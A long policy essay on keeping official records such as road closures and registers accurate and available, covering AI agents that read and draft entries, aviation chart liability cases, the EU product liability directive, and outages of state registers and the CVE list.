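Ordinary code should copy these fields from the server to the booking, without the model retyping them. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) tested this approach with references from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. A model with only web search corrupted the details of 6.7 per cent of references, often by changing an unfamiliar name to a more common one. Access through MCP cut that to zero. With that access, 47 per cent of references matched perfectly when the model wrote out the retrieved record, and 83 per cent did when software exported it directly. Either way, about 15 per cent were for the wrong paper because the request was ambiguous, and a better interface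 for copying data can't fix that.

The server can also compare the dates, so that smaller models don't have to. If the agent sends the road and the expected arrival time, the server can reply that the closure is in force, not yet in force or expired at that time.

### Booking a van the day after a closure expires

At 8 a.m. on Saturday 7 November, a parcel firm's agent is planning a 2 p.m. delivery beyond Mill Lane. It receives the entry in the table, which expired at 6 p.m. on Friday. The detour adds ten minutes.

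An agent that ignores the end date sends the van on a detour and probably wastes ten minutes, but one that treats the date as proof that the road is open may send the van to a barrier, because roadworks can overrun. The entry shows that the council's crew last checked on Thursday and that the update due on Friday evening never came, so the state of the road is unknown.

The agent should first check the server again for the latest version and for any new closure with the same road identifier, which takes about a second. The van then takes Mill Lane if the council has confirmed the reopening, or another route if it has extended the closure.

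If there is no news, the choice depends on how much time a mistake would lose. Suppose a van that meets the barrier loses 45 minutes. Mill Lane is then worth taking if the chance of an overrun is below 10 in 45, or about 22 per cent. An articulated lorry that can't turn round might lose three hours, which lowers the threshold to about 6 per cent. If one closure in ten overruns, the van should take Mill Lane and the lorry should go round. Councils could help by publishing how often their closures overrun.

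The agent should then put its assumption in the driver's instructions ("closure ended Friday, reopening not confirmed"), store the version of the entry it used, and check again just before the van leaves.

Agents are bad at deciding when to check a record again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, compared models with human annotators on when an earlier answer had become too old to reuse, in situations from stock prices to published regulations. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and even with timestamps none scored above 65 per cent. Prompting helped most models only a little, while further training on such cases looked more promising. Until models improve, the firm's software should schedule the recheck before departure instead of leaving the decision to the agent.

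An agent that saves the closure for next week's plans in effect republishes it, with the usual risk that corrections don't reach its copy. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that research concentrates on storing and retrieving that information, with less work on governing it or undoing its effects. The terms of access could help by requiring agents to discard an entry when its next update is due.

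### Agents as editors

Mendoza and colleagues point out that MCP servers can write data as well as read it. For England's old traffic orders, an agent could read a council's paper copies and propose an electronic entry for each, far faster than staff could type them.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a review process for similar work, classifying sensor data from heating and cooling equipment. The process would work roughly as follows for the Mill Lane speed limit.

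1. One agent reads the order and proposes that the 30 limit starts 40 metres north of the junction, quoting the passage it relied on.
2. If the proposal is uncertain, other agents add arguments for and against it, each with a source. One might cite an amending order of 2019 that moved the start.
3. A council officer accepts, rejects, changes or adds arguments. Nothing enters the record before this.
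4. The system stores the evidence, the officer's changes, the model version and the officer's name, and never overwrites them.

This is better than an "approve" button, which leaves no trace of what the reviewer checked. A later investigator could also see whether an error came from the agent, the officer or the order. But nobody has yet measured whether officers who work this way make fewer mistakes. The paper has one worked case supported by software and one illustrative case, for which the authors chose the strength of each argument themselves.

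In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) propose rules for the stage when agents read documents. Each document has a steward who approves it, and agents see only approved versions. Each version's history entry contains a code computed from the one before, so later tampering shows, and a log records which version an agent used. With such a log, a parcel firm could check exactly which closure entry its agent had read.

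The test evidence for the governed store is thin. On 30 questions designed to expose outdated versions, its answers passed 97 per cent of the time, against 90 to 93 per cent for keyword search, a difference of one or two answers. In a second test, both methods returned identical documents every time someone repeated a query. The lead author's company, PromptOwl, has a commercial interest in the idea. The approval rules and the log make sense without these results.

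How much an agent may do alone should depend on the harm a wrong change could cause. Marking an entry as disputed is fairly safe, because vehicles then use the lower limit, though the custodian should cap how many entries one operator can mark in a day. An agent may draft changes to speed limits and closures, but an officer should commit them. Agents shouldn't have permission to write constitutive entries, such as vehicle authorisations. Custodians should issue separate credentials for reading and writing, so a delivery agent can't change a closure by mistake.

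The weak point is the officer who checks the agent's work. Suppose an agent converts 10,000 old orders and makes errors in 200 of them. Checking every order at three minutes each takes 500 hours, and the officer's attention will flag. The council can measure how many errors the officer misses by mixing in 50 proposals that it knows to be wrong. If the officer catches 40 of them, about one real error in five is getting through, which leaves roughly 40 in the record, or 1 entry in 250. A second officer who checks independently and just as well would cut that to about eight. The planted mistakes have to resemble the agent's own, such as a misplaced starting point or a missed amendment, because catching an obvious error like a 300 mph speed limit doesn't show that the officer would catch a subtle one.

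## Deciding who is liable when a wrong entry causes harm

Even if a council checks its old orders carefully, some wrong entries will stay in the record, and one may eventually lead to an injury. The injured person won't have chosen the map and may not know it existed. There may be three or four firms between the council that made the entry and the car that acted on it, and each can plausibly blame the next. American courts dealt with a similar chain in aviation long before cars used HD maps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes procedures for landing in cloud, private companies draw them as charts, and pilots fly by the charts.

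### Four crashes and one chart publisher

The four leading cases all concern Jeppesen, the dominant American chart company. They depend on the difference between negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, and strict liability, where it pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was.

In November 1964 a Bonanza Air Lines plane flew into a hill near Las Vegas at night in a snowstorm, killing all 29 people on board. Every figure on the landing chart was right, but Jeppesen had drawn the side view and the overhead view at scales that differed by a factor of five, when most of the airline's 67 charts used roughly the same scale for both. In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company*, the trial judge, Hall, held in 1978 that this made the chart defective. He put 80 per cent of the fault on Jeppesen and 20 per cent on the airline, which had let new charts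 go straight to its pilots without checking that they had studied them. Hall gave Jeppesen the larger share because an airline's mistake endangers one plane at a time, whereas a bad chart endangers everyone who flies by it. A wrong speed limit sent to a whole fleet likewise endangers everyone who relies on it.

*Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983) concerned a small plane that crashed on its way to the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia. Jeppesen's chart had wrongly shown a full instrument landing system there. Jeppesen argued that it sold a service, not a product. The court replied that someone who draws up plans for one client may be providing a service, but a firm that prints the same chart for every pilot is liable for accidents caused by defects in the chart.

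A California appeal court adopted that reasoning in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985). A company jet had hit Johnson Hill, near Adirondack Airport in New York, 117 feet below the top. Jeppesen's chart left out the hill, the highest ground in the area, and showed a lower one nearby that the jet would have cleared by about 150 feet. Jeppesen's own manual required staff to chart the highest points. The jury blamed only the crew, for flying below the legal minimum, but the trial judge had not let it consider strict liability, which he thought covered only things like explosives. Gates found it hard to imagine anything on sale with more potential to kill than a landing chart without the highest hill. The ruling settled the legal question but sent the case back without making Jeppesen pay.

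In these three cases the mistake was Jeppesen's own, but in *Brocklesby v. United States* the chart correctly showed what the FAA had written. On 8 September 1973 a World Airways cargo plane descended towards Cold Bay, Alaska, in cloud, levelled off at 3,500 feet and hit the 4,961-foot Mount Dutton, killing all six people on board. The airline and the victims' families sued the government and Jeppesen (Beezer, 1985). The families argued that the procedure should have included an arc around the airport on which planes had to stay above 8,000 feet.

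Jeppesen argued that it had no control over a government procedure. The appeal court rejected this defence because the company could detect errors in FAA data and had a way to ask for corrections. Its staff were supposed to check that data for consistency and completeness, but they had not compared the procedure with the FAA's separate list of places where the radio beacon was unreliable. The ruling matters to republishers of traffic orders because a court can most easily fault a firm for missing an official error when that firm advertises its quality checks.

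### Jeppesen's claim against the government

The jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen. The government had meanwhile settled with the families for $5 million. With interest added and the settlement deducted, Jeppesen paid $12.8 million in 1985, plus further interest.

Before the trial the government had agreed to reimburse Jeppesen for whatever part of the judgment came from the FAA's design of the procedure. The trial judge refused to ask the jury which part that was, so a second court had to reconstruct what the jury must have thought from the transcript of a 49-day trial. Futey, in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, concluded that there had been two causes:

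- **The FAA's omission.** An FAA employee had drawn the 8,000-foot arc into the procedure, and a superior had deleted it before publication.
- **Jeppesen's omission.** The chart didn't mention that the beacon was unreliable below certain heights, although the FAA had published this elsewhere. By the time the crew looked it up, they were lost.

Correcting either one would have prevented the crash. Jeppesen's catalogue had also promised pilots "EVERYTHING you need" on one page. Futey therefore ruled for partial reimbursement and ordered both sides to submit expert evidence within 90 days on how to split the blame. The percentages were still undecided at least 17 years after the crash.

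With a log of the deleted arc and of what Jeppesen's staff checked, the parties could have argued about percentages in the first year.

### Why a mushroom book is different

In 1991 the federal appeals court that had decided *Brocklesby* heard a claim from two people who needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms. The court held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers physical things and the contents of a book are ideas and expression. It also held that publishers had no duty to check what their authors wrote, and feared that such a duty would make people afraid to publish.

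The judges still had to explain how charts differ from books. They compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and a book to a manual on how to use a compass. The comparison is a little strained, since a pilot reads a chart much as a forager reads a mushroom guide. But the court was right to ask how people use the information, because readers are expected to judge what a book says and a pilot flying in cloud can't do that with a chart.

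By that reasoning, a file of speed limits that a car follows automatically is much closer to the compass, and a website that explains parking law is closer to the book. An AI agent's written answer about whether Mill Lane is open would be harder to classify. It resembles the book if a person reads it and decides what to do, but it is more like the compass if the agent books the van itself, because no person has judged the answer.

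### When the government stands behind the copy

The *Brocklesby* verdict was awkward because American law lets people sue the federal government for negligence but not under strict liability. So the agency that deleted the arc could be liable only if it had been careless, while the firm that copied its procedure could be liable even if it had been careful.

Congress later changed this by statute. Under Part 15 of the federal aviation regulations, the government indemnifies a publisher, meaning it covers the cost, when the publisher becomes liable for a chart that accurately depicts a defective FAA procedure or airway. The indemnity also covers aeronautical data shown on a cockpit display (eCFR).

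In the Cold Bay crash, the indemnity would probably have covered the missing arc but not the missing warning about the beacon, which Jeppesen left off. It is sensible to hold the publisher liable for copying errors and the government liable for errors in the content, but this removes the pressure on publishers to look for the government's mistakes. A land version should pay only if the republisher had reported any discrepancy it knew of.

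### Europe's new rules on products and data

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It keeps strict liability for defective products and extends it to software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, loss of private data, or damage to property not used exclusively for work.

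The European Union states in the directive's preamble that information is not a product, so the content of a digital file creates no liability under the directive. A closure entry is surely information, so this looks like the mushroom case. But the directive treats a related service, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, as a component of the product. The preamble's first example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A closure entry that is outside the directive while it is only in a council's file can therefore come under it once a car depends on the feed.

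The car maker is liable for a component only if it is within the "manufacturer's control". This covers anything the maker builds in or supplies itself, and anything a third party supplies with the maker's consent. Merely letting other companies' services connect to the car, or recommending certain brands, doesn't count as consent. For example, a live map that the dashboard presents as part of the car is within the maker's control, but an app on a phone that the owner mounts on the dashboard is not.

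Several familiar defences fail once control exists:

1. **"The car was fine when we sold it."** A manufacturer can normally escape by showing that the defect probably arose later. It can't if the cause was a related service, software, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.
2. **"Somebody else caused it."** If a hacker alters the feed, or a contractor puts the barriers on the wrong street, the manufacturer of a defective car still owes the victim the full amount. Only the victim's own fault can reduce it.
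3. **"The terms said for information only."** Neither a contract nor national law may limit liability towards the injured person. The preamble rules out financial ceilings too, and adds that warnings don't make a defective product safe.

The point about updates matters for cars like the Welsh ones with SD cards. The directive imposes no duty to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable if an owner never installs one. But a car maker that stops sending new speed limits after five years may not be able to use the passage of time as a defence. The preamble discusses missing updates mainly in terms of cybersecurity, so courts will have to decide whether new map data counts as a "software update", and it is safer for a car maker to assume that it does.

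One defence lets a manufacturer escape liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. If a government ordered automated cars to obey its record even where a sign contradicted it, and the record was wrong, the car maker could plead that it had only followed the law. The injured person would be left with a claim against the government. Any state that gives its record priority over the sign should, in the same statute, accept liability for the record's errors.

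The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, such as a duty to log its operation. Because Europe's approval rules don't require a driverless vehicle to log its map version, failing to log it wouldn't trigger this presumption.

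### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries must pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

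Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag was due to vote on its act on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that month. The act applies from 9 December, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Sweden will be slightly late. Its parliamentary committee backed a bill that would start on 1 January 2027, with a vote planned for 25 November (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*).

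Somebody injured in a country that misses the deadline can't rely on the directive directly against a company. The national court must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Either route is slower than an ordinary claim.

*Wist een software-update je foto's?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026) tells Dutch consumers that the old rules still apply to whatever they already own. A car first sold in November 2026 will therefore stay under those rules even if it gets a new map in 2028, unless an update changes the car so much that the law treats it as a new product. For several years, the old rules will cover most cars on European roads.

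National laws are supposed to match, but they already differ in some details. Finland's draft omits the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. This probably matters little for records, since anyone can discover a wrongly recorded road closure by checking the road.

### AI agents and lost money

Under the directive, an AI agent is software, so its seller is strictly liable if a defect in it injures someone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that this liability doesn't cover purely financial losses. It contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause. If a parcel firm's agent misses a reopened road and wastes 10,000 euros on detours, the firm has to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover the money.

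Liability also depends on which part failed. An agent that misreads a correct closure entry is defective, but one that accurately repeats a wrong entry from a website it found while running is harder to call defective, because its maker neither chose the website nor consented to its use. A claimant would have to argue that a safe agent would have consulted the custodian first.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the firms involved in one AI system. In October 2026 the parliament's centrist groups disagreed about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc,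 2026), so organizations can't count on a new law soon.

### Suing the council

A council that gives away its closure data is unlikely to face a claim under the directive, because its file is information and a free public service is probably not a commercial activity. It can still face a negligence claim under national law, and the outcome depends heavily on whether it published wrong data or none.

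English courts have been fairly strict about wrong entries. In *Ministry of Housing v Sharp* (1970), a council clerk overlooked an entry in the register of local land charges and issued a clear certificate. The buyer took the land free of a debt to the ministry, which recovered its loss from the council. An authority is less likely to be liable for failing to provide information. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a driver braked at the crest of a hill, skidded into a bus and was severely injured. The word "SLOW" had once been painted on the road there but had worn away. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to warn her of an obvious hazard.

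No court has yet applied either case to digital traffic orders, and because these orders are copies without legal force, a council could more easily argue that nobody should have relied on them. But a cautious council lawyer who read both judgments might well advise against publishing anything the council doesn't have to.

American law is similar. In *Indian Towing* (1955) the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse, but that once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. Courts have applied the same idea to government charts. In *Reminga v. United States* (1980) the government was liable after a plane hit the wire of a television tower that a government chart had shown in the wrong place.

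This duty can end once the record's custodian publishes a correction, though. In *De Bardeleben* (1971), a ship's anchor broke a gas pipeline that was missing from the ship's old chart. The government had already published the correction, so the shipowner bore the loss. A custodian of road data should therefore keep proof of when it published each numbered correction.

Under German law, the state is liable for an official's breach of duty, but if the official was merely negligent, the state pays only when the victim can't get compensation elsewhere. Courts make exceptions, notably for breaches of the state's duty to keep roads safe.

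### Deaths on a navigation app's route

In September 2022 Philip Paxson was driving home at night in Hickory, North Carolina, when Google Maps directed him over a bridge that had partly collapsed nine years earlier. There were no barriers, and he drowned. His family sued Google and several local companies in 2023. According to the lawsuit, residents had reported the bridge to Google, and one had a November 2020 email from the company confirming that it was reviewing her report.

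Neither the state nor the local authority maintained the bridge, so no custodian could have held a correct record of it. The discrepancy reports are therefore the most important evidence. A firm that has never heard of a hazard can argue that it took reasonable care, but this is hard to argue if someone emailed the firm about the hazard two years earlier. As a result, a firm can protect itself by making errors difficult to report. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a reporting channel and giving the firm a fixed period after each report, perhaps a few days for a dangerous entry, before the report counts against it.

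In November 2024 three men died in Uttar Pradesh, India, when their car went off a bridge that a flood had partly destroyed. They had reportedly been following Google Maps. Police opened a case against engineers of the state's public works department and an unnamed Google Maps official. In 2011 a Utah court dismissed a claim against Google by a woman who was hit by a car after Google's walking directions took her along a highway. The court held that Google owed her no duty.

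All of these involved a person who could, in principle, have seen the danger. A self-driving car has no such person, so a defendant can't share the blame with a driver.

### Britain protects the user and sends the bill to the insurer

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. If it drives at 50 mph in a 30 mph zone because of an outdated speed-limit entry, the company behind the self-driving system answers to the regulator. The person in the seat remains responsible for things like insurance and parking, and must take over when the car properly asks. The government has aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

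Under an Act of 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover from anyone else who is liable. The insurer may refuse to pay a customer who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical software update, but it must still pay other victims.

The great merit of the system is that the victim doesn't have to find out whether the fault lay in the map, the camera or the council's file. The insurer has the staff, money and motive to do that. The system's weakness is that the insurer can recover its costs only if somebody else is liable. If the mistake came from a free public feed, there may be nobody to recover from, and the cost ends up in premiums.

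### One injury, three sources

Suppose a new automated car, first sold in January 2027, is driving itself through Aachen at dusk. A burst main has closed a street, and people are walking in the road because workmen have dug up the pavement. The closure entry is wrongly attached to the parallel street, so the car turns into the closed one, detects the pedestrians late and injures one of them. The injured woman was not at fault, and her medical care, lost earnings and other losses come to 1 million euros.

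In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is liable without fault, up to limits well above €1 million. The keeper's insurer pays the injured person the same amount wherever the wrong entry came from. If the insurer then recovers everything from the car maker under the new product liability act, the amount the car maker can pass on depends on the source of the entry.

**The car maker's contractor supplied the feed.** The feed is a related service within the car maker's control, and a defective component. The contractor should be liable alongside the car maker, but a court may have to confirm this because the article on who is liable doesn't name providers of related services. Contract and national law determine how the two firms divide the compensation. If the contractor put the closure on the wrong street and a court gives it 70 per cent of the blame, the car maker recovers 700,000 euros, if the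 contractor can pay. The directive allows a small software firm to agree with the car maker beforehand that it will owe the car maker nothing.

**The city's free feed supplied the wrong entry.** The car maker built the feed into its car, so the feed is within its control. Even if a court disagreed, the car itself looks defective, because a safe design shouldn't let one wrong entry send it into a crowd. Either way, the car maker pays. To recover anything from the city, it must show that an official was negligent and overcome the rule that the state pays last. If its lawyers see a one in five chance of recovering half of the 1 million euros in damages, the claim is worth 100,000 euros before costs.

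If the wrong entry came from a volunteer map, the volunteers owe nothing under the directive. It exempts free software developed outside commercial activity, and map data isn't software anyway. A firm that builds free software into its product is liable for defects in that software, and the same should hold for free data.

| Source of the entry | Pedestrian receives | Car maker recovers | Left with the car maker |
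|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 1,000,000 | 700,000 from the contractor | 300,000 |
| City's free feed | 1,000,000 | 100,000 on average from the city | 900,000 |
| Volunteer map | 1,000,000 | Nothing | 1,000,000 |

If the pedestrian had climbed over a barrier and a court put 20 per cent of the blame on her, each total would fall to 800,000. If the car's owner had installed the volunteer map against the maker's instructions, the maker might escape liability, and the insurer would have nobody to pursue.

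These amounts can lead the car maker to choose the more dangerous source. Suppose the contractor's feed causes two such accidents a year and the city's causes one. The car maker loses 600,000 a year with the contractor and 900,000 with the city, so it picks the contractor. A contractor that understood its risk would raise its fee by 1.4 million a year, which would remove this advantage. But a small contractor may be badly insured, or may not know its error rate.

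Insurance may not close the gap. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology-errors policies against the new rules, and a wrong closure entry could easily be covered by none of them. Insurers also dislike losses that happen together, because one wrong entry that sends 50 cars into the same street before anybody corrects it is much harder to price than one injury a year. A feed provider's liability is uncapped, so it could exceed the limit of its policy.

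### Strict liability, shared fault or a state guarantee

The usual argument for strict liability, that it makes people more careful, is only partly true for records. Suppose that one closure entry in 100,000 would cause a 1 million euro injury if nobody checked it, so the expected harm is 10 euros per entry. If a check costs 5 euros, a publisher will make it under either rule, to avoid paying an average of 10 euros under strict liability or being found careless under negligence. If it costs 20 euros, a publisher will skip it under either rule, since paying 10 is cheaper and no court should call it careless to skip a check that costs more than it saves. But under negligence the victim, not the publisher, then bears the loss.

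There is still good reason for strict liability, because a car maker can spread a loss of 1 million and an injured pedestrian can't. She also can't prove what happened inside a chain of databases, and this kind of difficulty is why California's courts moved away from negligence for products.

The fear that liability discourages sharing is sound in theory when publishers charge nothing. Suppose each entry is worth 200 euros to its users and creates 10 euros of liability for harm. A firm that sells entries for 30 euros each can absorb the liability. A council that gives them away loses 10 euros on each one and gains nothing, so it will stop publishing if it has a choice. The public then loses 200 euros of value per entry to avoid 10 euros of harm.

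There is little evidence that liability deters publishers of records. Jeppesen repeatedly lost in court and went on publishing charts, but it had paying subscribers. The disclaimer on the EU's law database suggests that public bodies do worry about liability, but nobody seems to have measured how much data governments withhold because of it rather than because of cost or inertia.

Comparative fault, where each party pays according to its share of the blame, is the fairest rule between firms, and it gives the council, the mapmaker and the fleet operator each a reason to do its part. But it is bad for the victim, who would have to sue all of them and wait. The Cold Bay litigation shows how long that can take. The European solution of paying the victim in full and letting the firms argue afterwards avoids most of this.

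A state guarantee can cover losses caused by errors in records that are published for free. England and Wales already have one for land. The Land Registry compensates people who suffer a loss because of a mistake in the register, without requiring proof that its staff were careless, though it can pay less or nothing to people who failed to take proper care themselves. The FAA indemnity does something similar for charts. A custodian that never pays damages out of its own budget has less reason to be accurate, so the state should charge at least part of each payment to the council or agency that made the entry, and publish the totals.

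The cost looks bearable. If official entries caused one injury like the one in Aachen each year, the guarantee would add 1 million euros a year to a record that costs 10 million to run. A levy on 50,000 automated vehicles could cover that at 20 euros per vehicle a year.

The best arrangement seems to be to make the car maker or fleet operator strictly liable to the victim, divide the loss among the paid firms according to fault, and have the state guarantee official data. Volunteers should owe nothing unless they deliberately made the wrong entry. The guarantee should apply only if the firm's copy matched the official entry and the firm had loaded the latest correction within a set time and reported any contradiction its cars had already detected. In the Aachen case, the city would then reimburse the car maker if the city's own feed had put the closure on the wrong street. If the feed had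 been right for two days and the car still had the old version, the car maker would bear the loss.

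## Protecting the record from attack, failure and withdrawal

A state guarantee can compensate people harmed by a wrong entry, but it can't restore a record that has gone offline. Custodians have to plan for attacks, their own mistakes, and the withdrawal of a funder or government. Since 2023, each of these has halted an official record or nearly done so. One record was back the next morning, while another still lacked some of its services ten months later.

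### Two attacks on state registers

On 19 December 2024 attackers took most of Ukraine's state registers offline. The justice ministry runs about 60 of them. According to The Record's *Cyberattack on Ukraine’s state registers disrupts marriage registration, real estate deals*, officials went back to recording births, marriages and deaths on paper, and property sales stopped because they depend on register entries. The government extended some draft deferments by a month because people normally renewed them through an app that reads the registers.

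The Security Service of Ukraine (*SSU Cyber Security Department*) blames a group linked to Russian military intelligence for the attack. How the attackers got in is less clear, though the explanations offered could all be true. A member of parliament quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Recent Russian cyberattack facilitated by top-level account, MP says* said they broke in through a top-level account, and elsewhere he suggested phishing or a bribed employee. In April 2025 a senior official told the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (*Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine’s Digital Sovereignty*, 2025) that the attackers had prepared in advance and spread malicious software.

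After a Russian cyberattack on Justice Ministry registers, Ukraine's prime minister told parliament that every register had a backup from 18 December (Interfax-Ukraine, *Premier says restoration of Justice Ministry registers*). Three notarial registers came back on 30 December (Kryzhnyi, 2024, *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack*). Online marriage and birth registration returned on 4 January and the companies register on 9 January (Ukrinform, *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*). On 20 January the ministry announced that the infrastructure was working again, though notaries still had limited access to the property register while staff caught up on missed entries (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025, *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack*).

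A pro-Russian group called XakNet claimed to have deleted the backups on servers in Poland too. The recovery suggests that at least one full copy survived. Ukraine has since decided that state bodies must keep backups inside the country and may keep others abroad. That seems right, since a missile can destroy a copy in Kyiv and a foreign host can fail or refuse access. But keeping copies in two places doesn't help if one administrator's password can delete both.

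On 5 January 2025, ransomware hit the office that runs Slovakia's land registry. The registry is the only record of who owns land and buildings there, according to Kinstellar's *Ransomware attack on Slovakia’s Real Estate Register causes nationwide outage* (2025). Property rights arise, change and end through registration (Supreme Audit Office of Slovakia, *Land registry deposits delayed*), so no buyer could become an owner until the office could register transfers again.

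The data seems to have survived. Opposition politicians who met the head of the office said the office had four backups, the attackers had compromised only one, and the newest dated from 3 January (TASR's *Opposition*). The attack came on a Sunday, so the newest backup can't have been missing many entries. The attackers demanded €12 million, which the state didn't pay.

Restoring the service took far longer. STVR's *Slovak cadastral office launches online platform* reported that a stopgap website first showed ownership data frozen at 3 January. Records with daily updates returned on 28 February. VÚGK, the state institute that supports the registry, writes in its annual report that a reduced version of the main portal opened on 14 March and that surveyors got their checking tools back only on 6 November. The office had isolated every compromised machine. Its head did not expect the government's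 security team to let it reuse backups of those systems, because they might contain malware (TASR's *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday*). So staff had the data but had to rebuild most of the systems that served it. State auditors had found major deficiencies in 2019, and later counted twelve outdated systems that didn't connect to one another.

Nobody has confirmed that either group of attackers changed any entries. Changing entries would be worse than taking a register offline because users might not notice. VÚGK wrote a program that recalculates the checksum of each land record and compares it with the stored one. This catches accidental damage and clumsy tampering, but not an intruder who changes an entry and updates its checksum, which anyone who knows the formula can do.

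### The deleted files behind the 2023 ground stop

Late on 10 January 2023, the American system that distributes NOTAMs, the urgent notices to pilots, became unreliable. Nolen told senators in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration* that contractors had deleted files by mistake while fixing the synchronisation between the live database and a backup. Engineers switched to a backup, and by early morning the system seemed to work, but the notices still had formatting errors. The FAA rebuilt the databases and at 7:15 a.m. stopped all departures in the country for about two hours. Claims Journal's *FAA Says ‘Unintentionally Deleted Files’ Prompted Computer Outage* (2023) counts more than 11,000 disrupted flights and calls it the first nationwide grounding since September 2001.

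The FAA had three backup databases in two cities. A synchronised copy protects against a fire or a broken disk, but not against a mistake in the original, because it also receives deletions and corrupted files. Afterwards the FAA added a delay so staff can stop bad data before it reaches the backup, and a requirement that more than one person take part in work on the database.

Delaying updates to the backup has only a small drawback. The FAA issues more than 4 million notices a year, or about 460 an hour. If the delay were one hour (the FAA hasn't published its own figure), staff who switched to the backup would have to resend up to 460 notices.

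In April 2026 the FAA shut down the older of its two notice systems. It plans to retire the other later in the year, after which a new service will be the "single authoritative source" (FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Completes Phase One Overhaul* (2026)). Pilots will then no longer get conflicting answers from two systems, but they will also have no second system to fall back on, and the announcement doesn't mention an independent backup.

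The last column of the table applies these outages to a record of speed limits. It assumes that each limit changes once every five years on average and that vehicles keep using the last copy they downloaded.

| Record | Went down | What came back, and when | Speed limits out of date by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| US notices to pilots | 10 January 2023 | Normal service the next morning | 0.02% |
| Ukraine's state registers | 19 December 2024 | First registers after 11 days, infrastructure after 32 | 0.6%, then 1.7% |
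| Slovakia's land registry | 5 January 2025 | Daily ownership data after 54 days, surveyors' tools after 305 | 2.9%, then 15% |

The road closure service needs a faster recovery plan than the speed limit service, because vehicles could probably manage with outdated speed limits for a month but couldn't manage with outdated closures for a day.

### Losing a record to a budget or an order

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives every publicly known software flaw a number, so that scanners, vendors and patching tools can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a non-profit company, runs the list under contract to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. In mid-April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to run out, and CISA extended it at the last minute for 11 months. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million. The list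 gained about 40,000 entries in 2024. At that rate, a one-month gap would have left more than 3,000 flaws without a shared number.

After a year of planning to move the list to a non-profit foundation, some members of its board launched the CVE Foundation that week to eliminate what they called "a single point of failure" (Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025)). CISA objected in *Mandate, Mission, and Momentum* that private owners have conflicts of interest and that the government is accountable to the public. The argument is reasonable in general, but it was weak coming from an agency that had nearly let the list lapse.

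The CVE programme is no longer in immediate danger of losing its funding. Its board heard in January 2026 that the money would last well beyond March, and the programme reportedly moved to a protected part of the budget, according to daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*. But the contract is secret even from board members, so they can't check when the next deadline falls.

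In June 2026 DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law. Officials later warned Congress that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The law can protect the programme and still let it adapt if it fixes the duty to publish and a long notice period before anyone may stop, and leaves the format to the custodian. On the separate problem of quality, CISA published a plan in September to improve the entries, but experts complained that it had not released the baseline figures needed to show any improvement (Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

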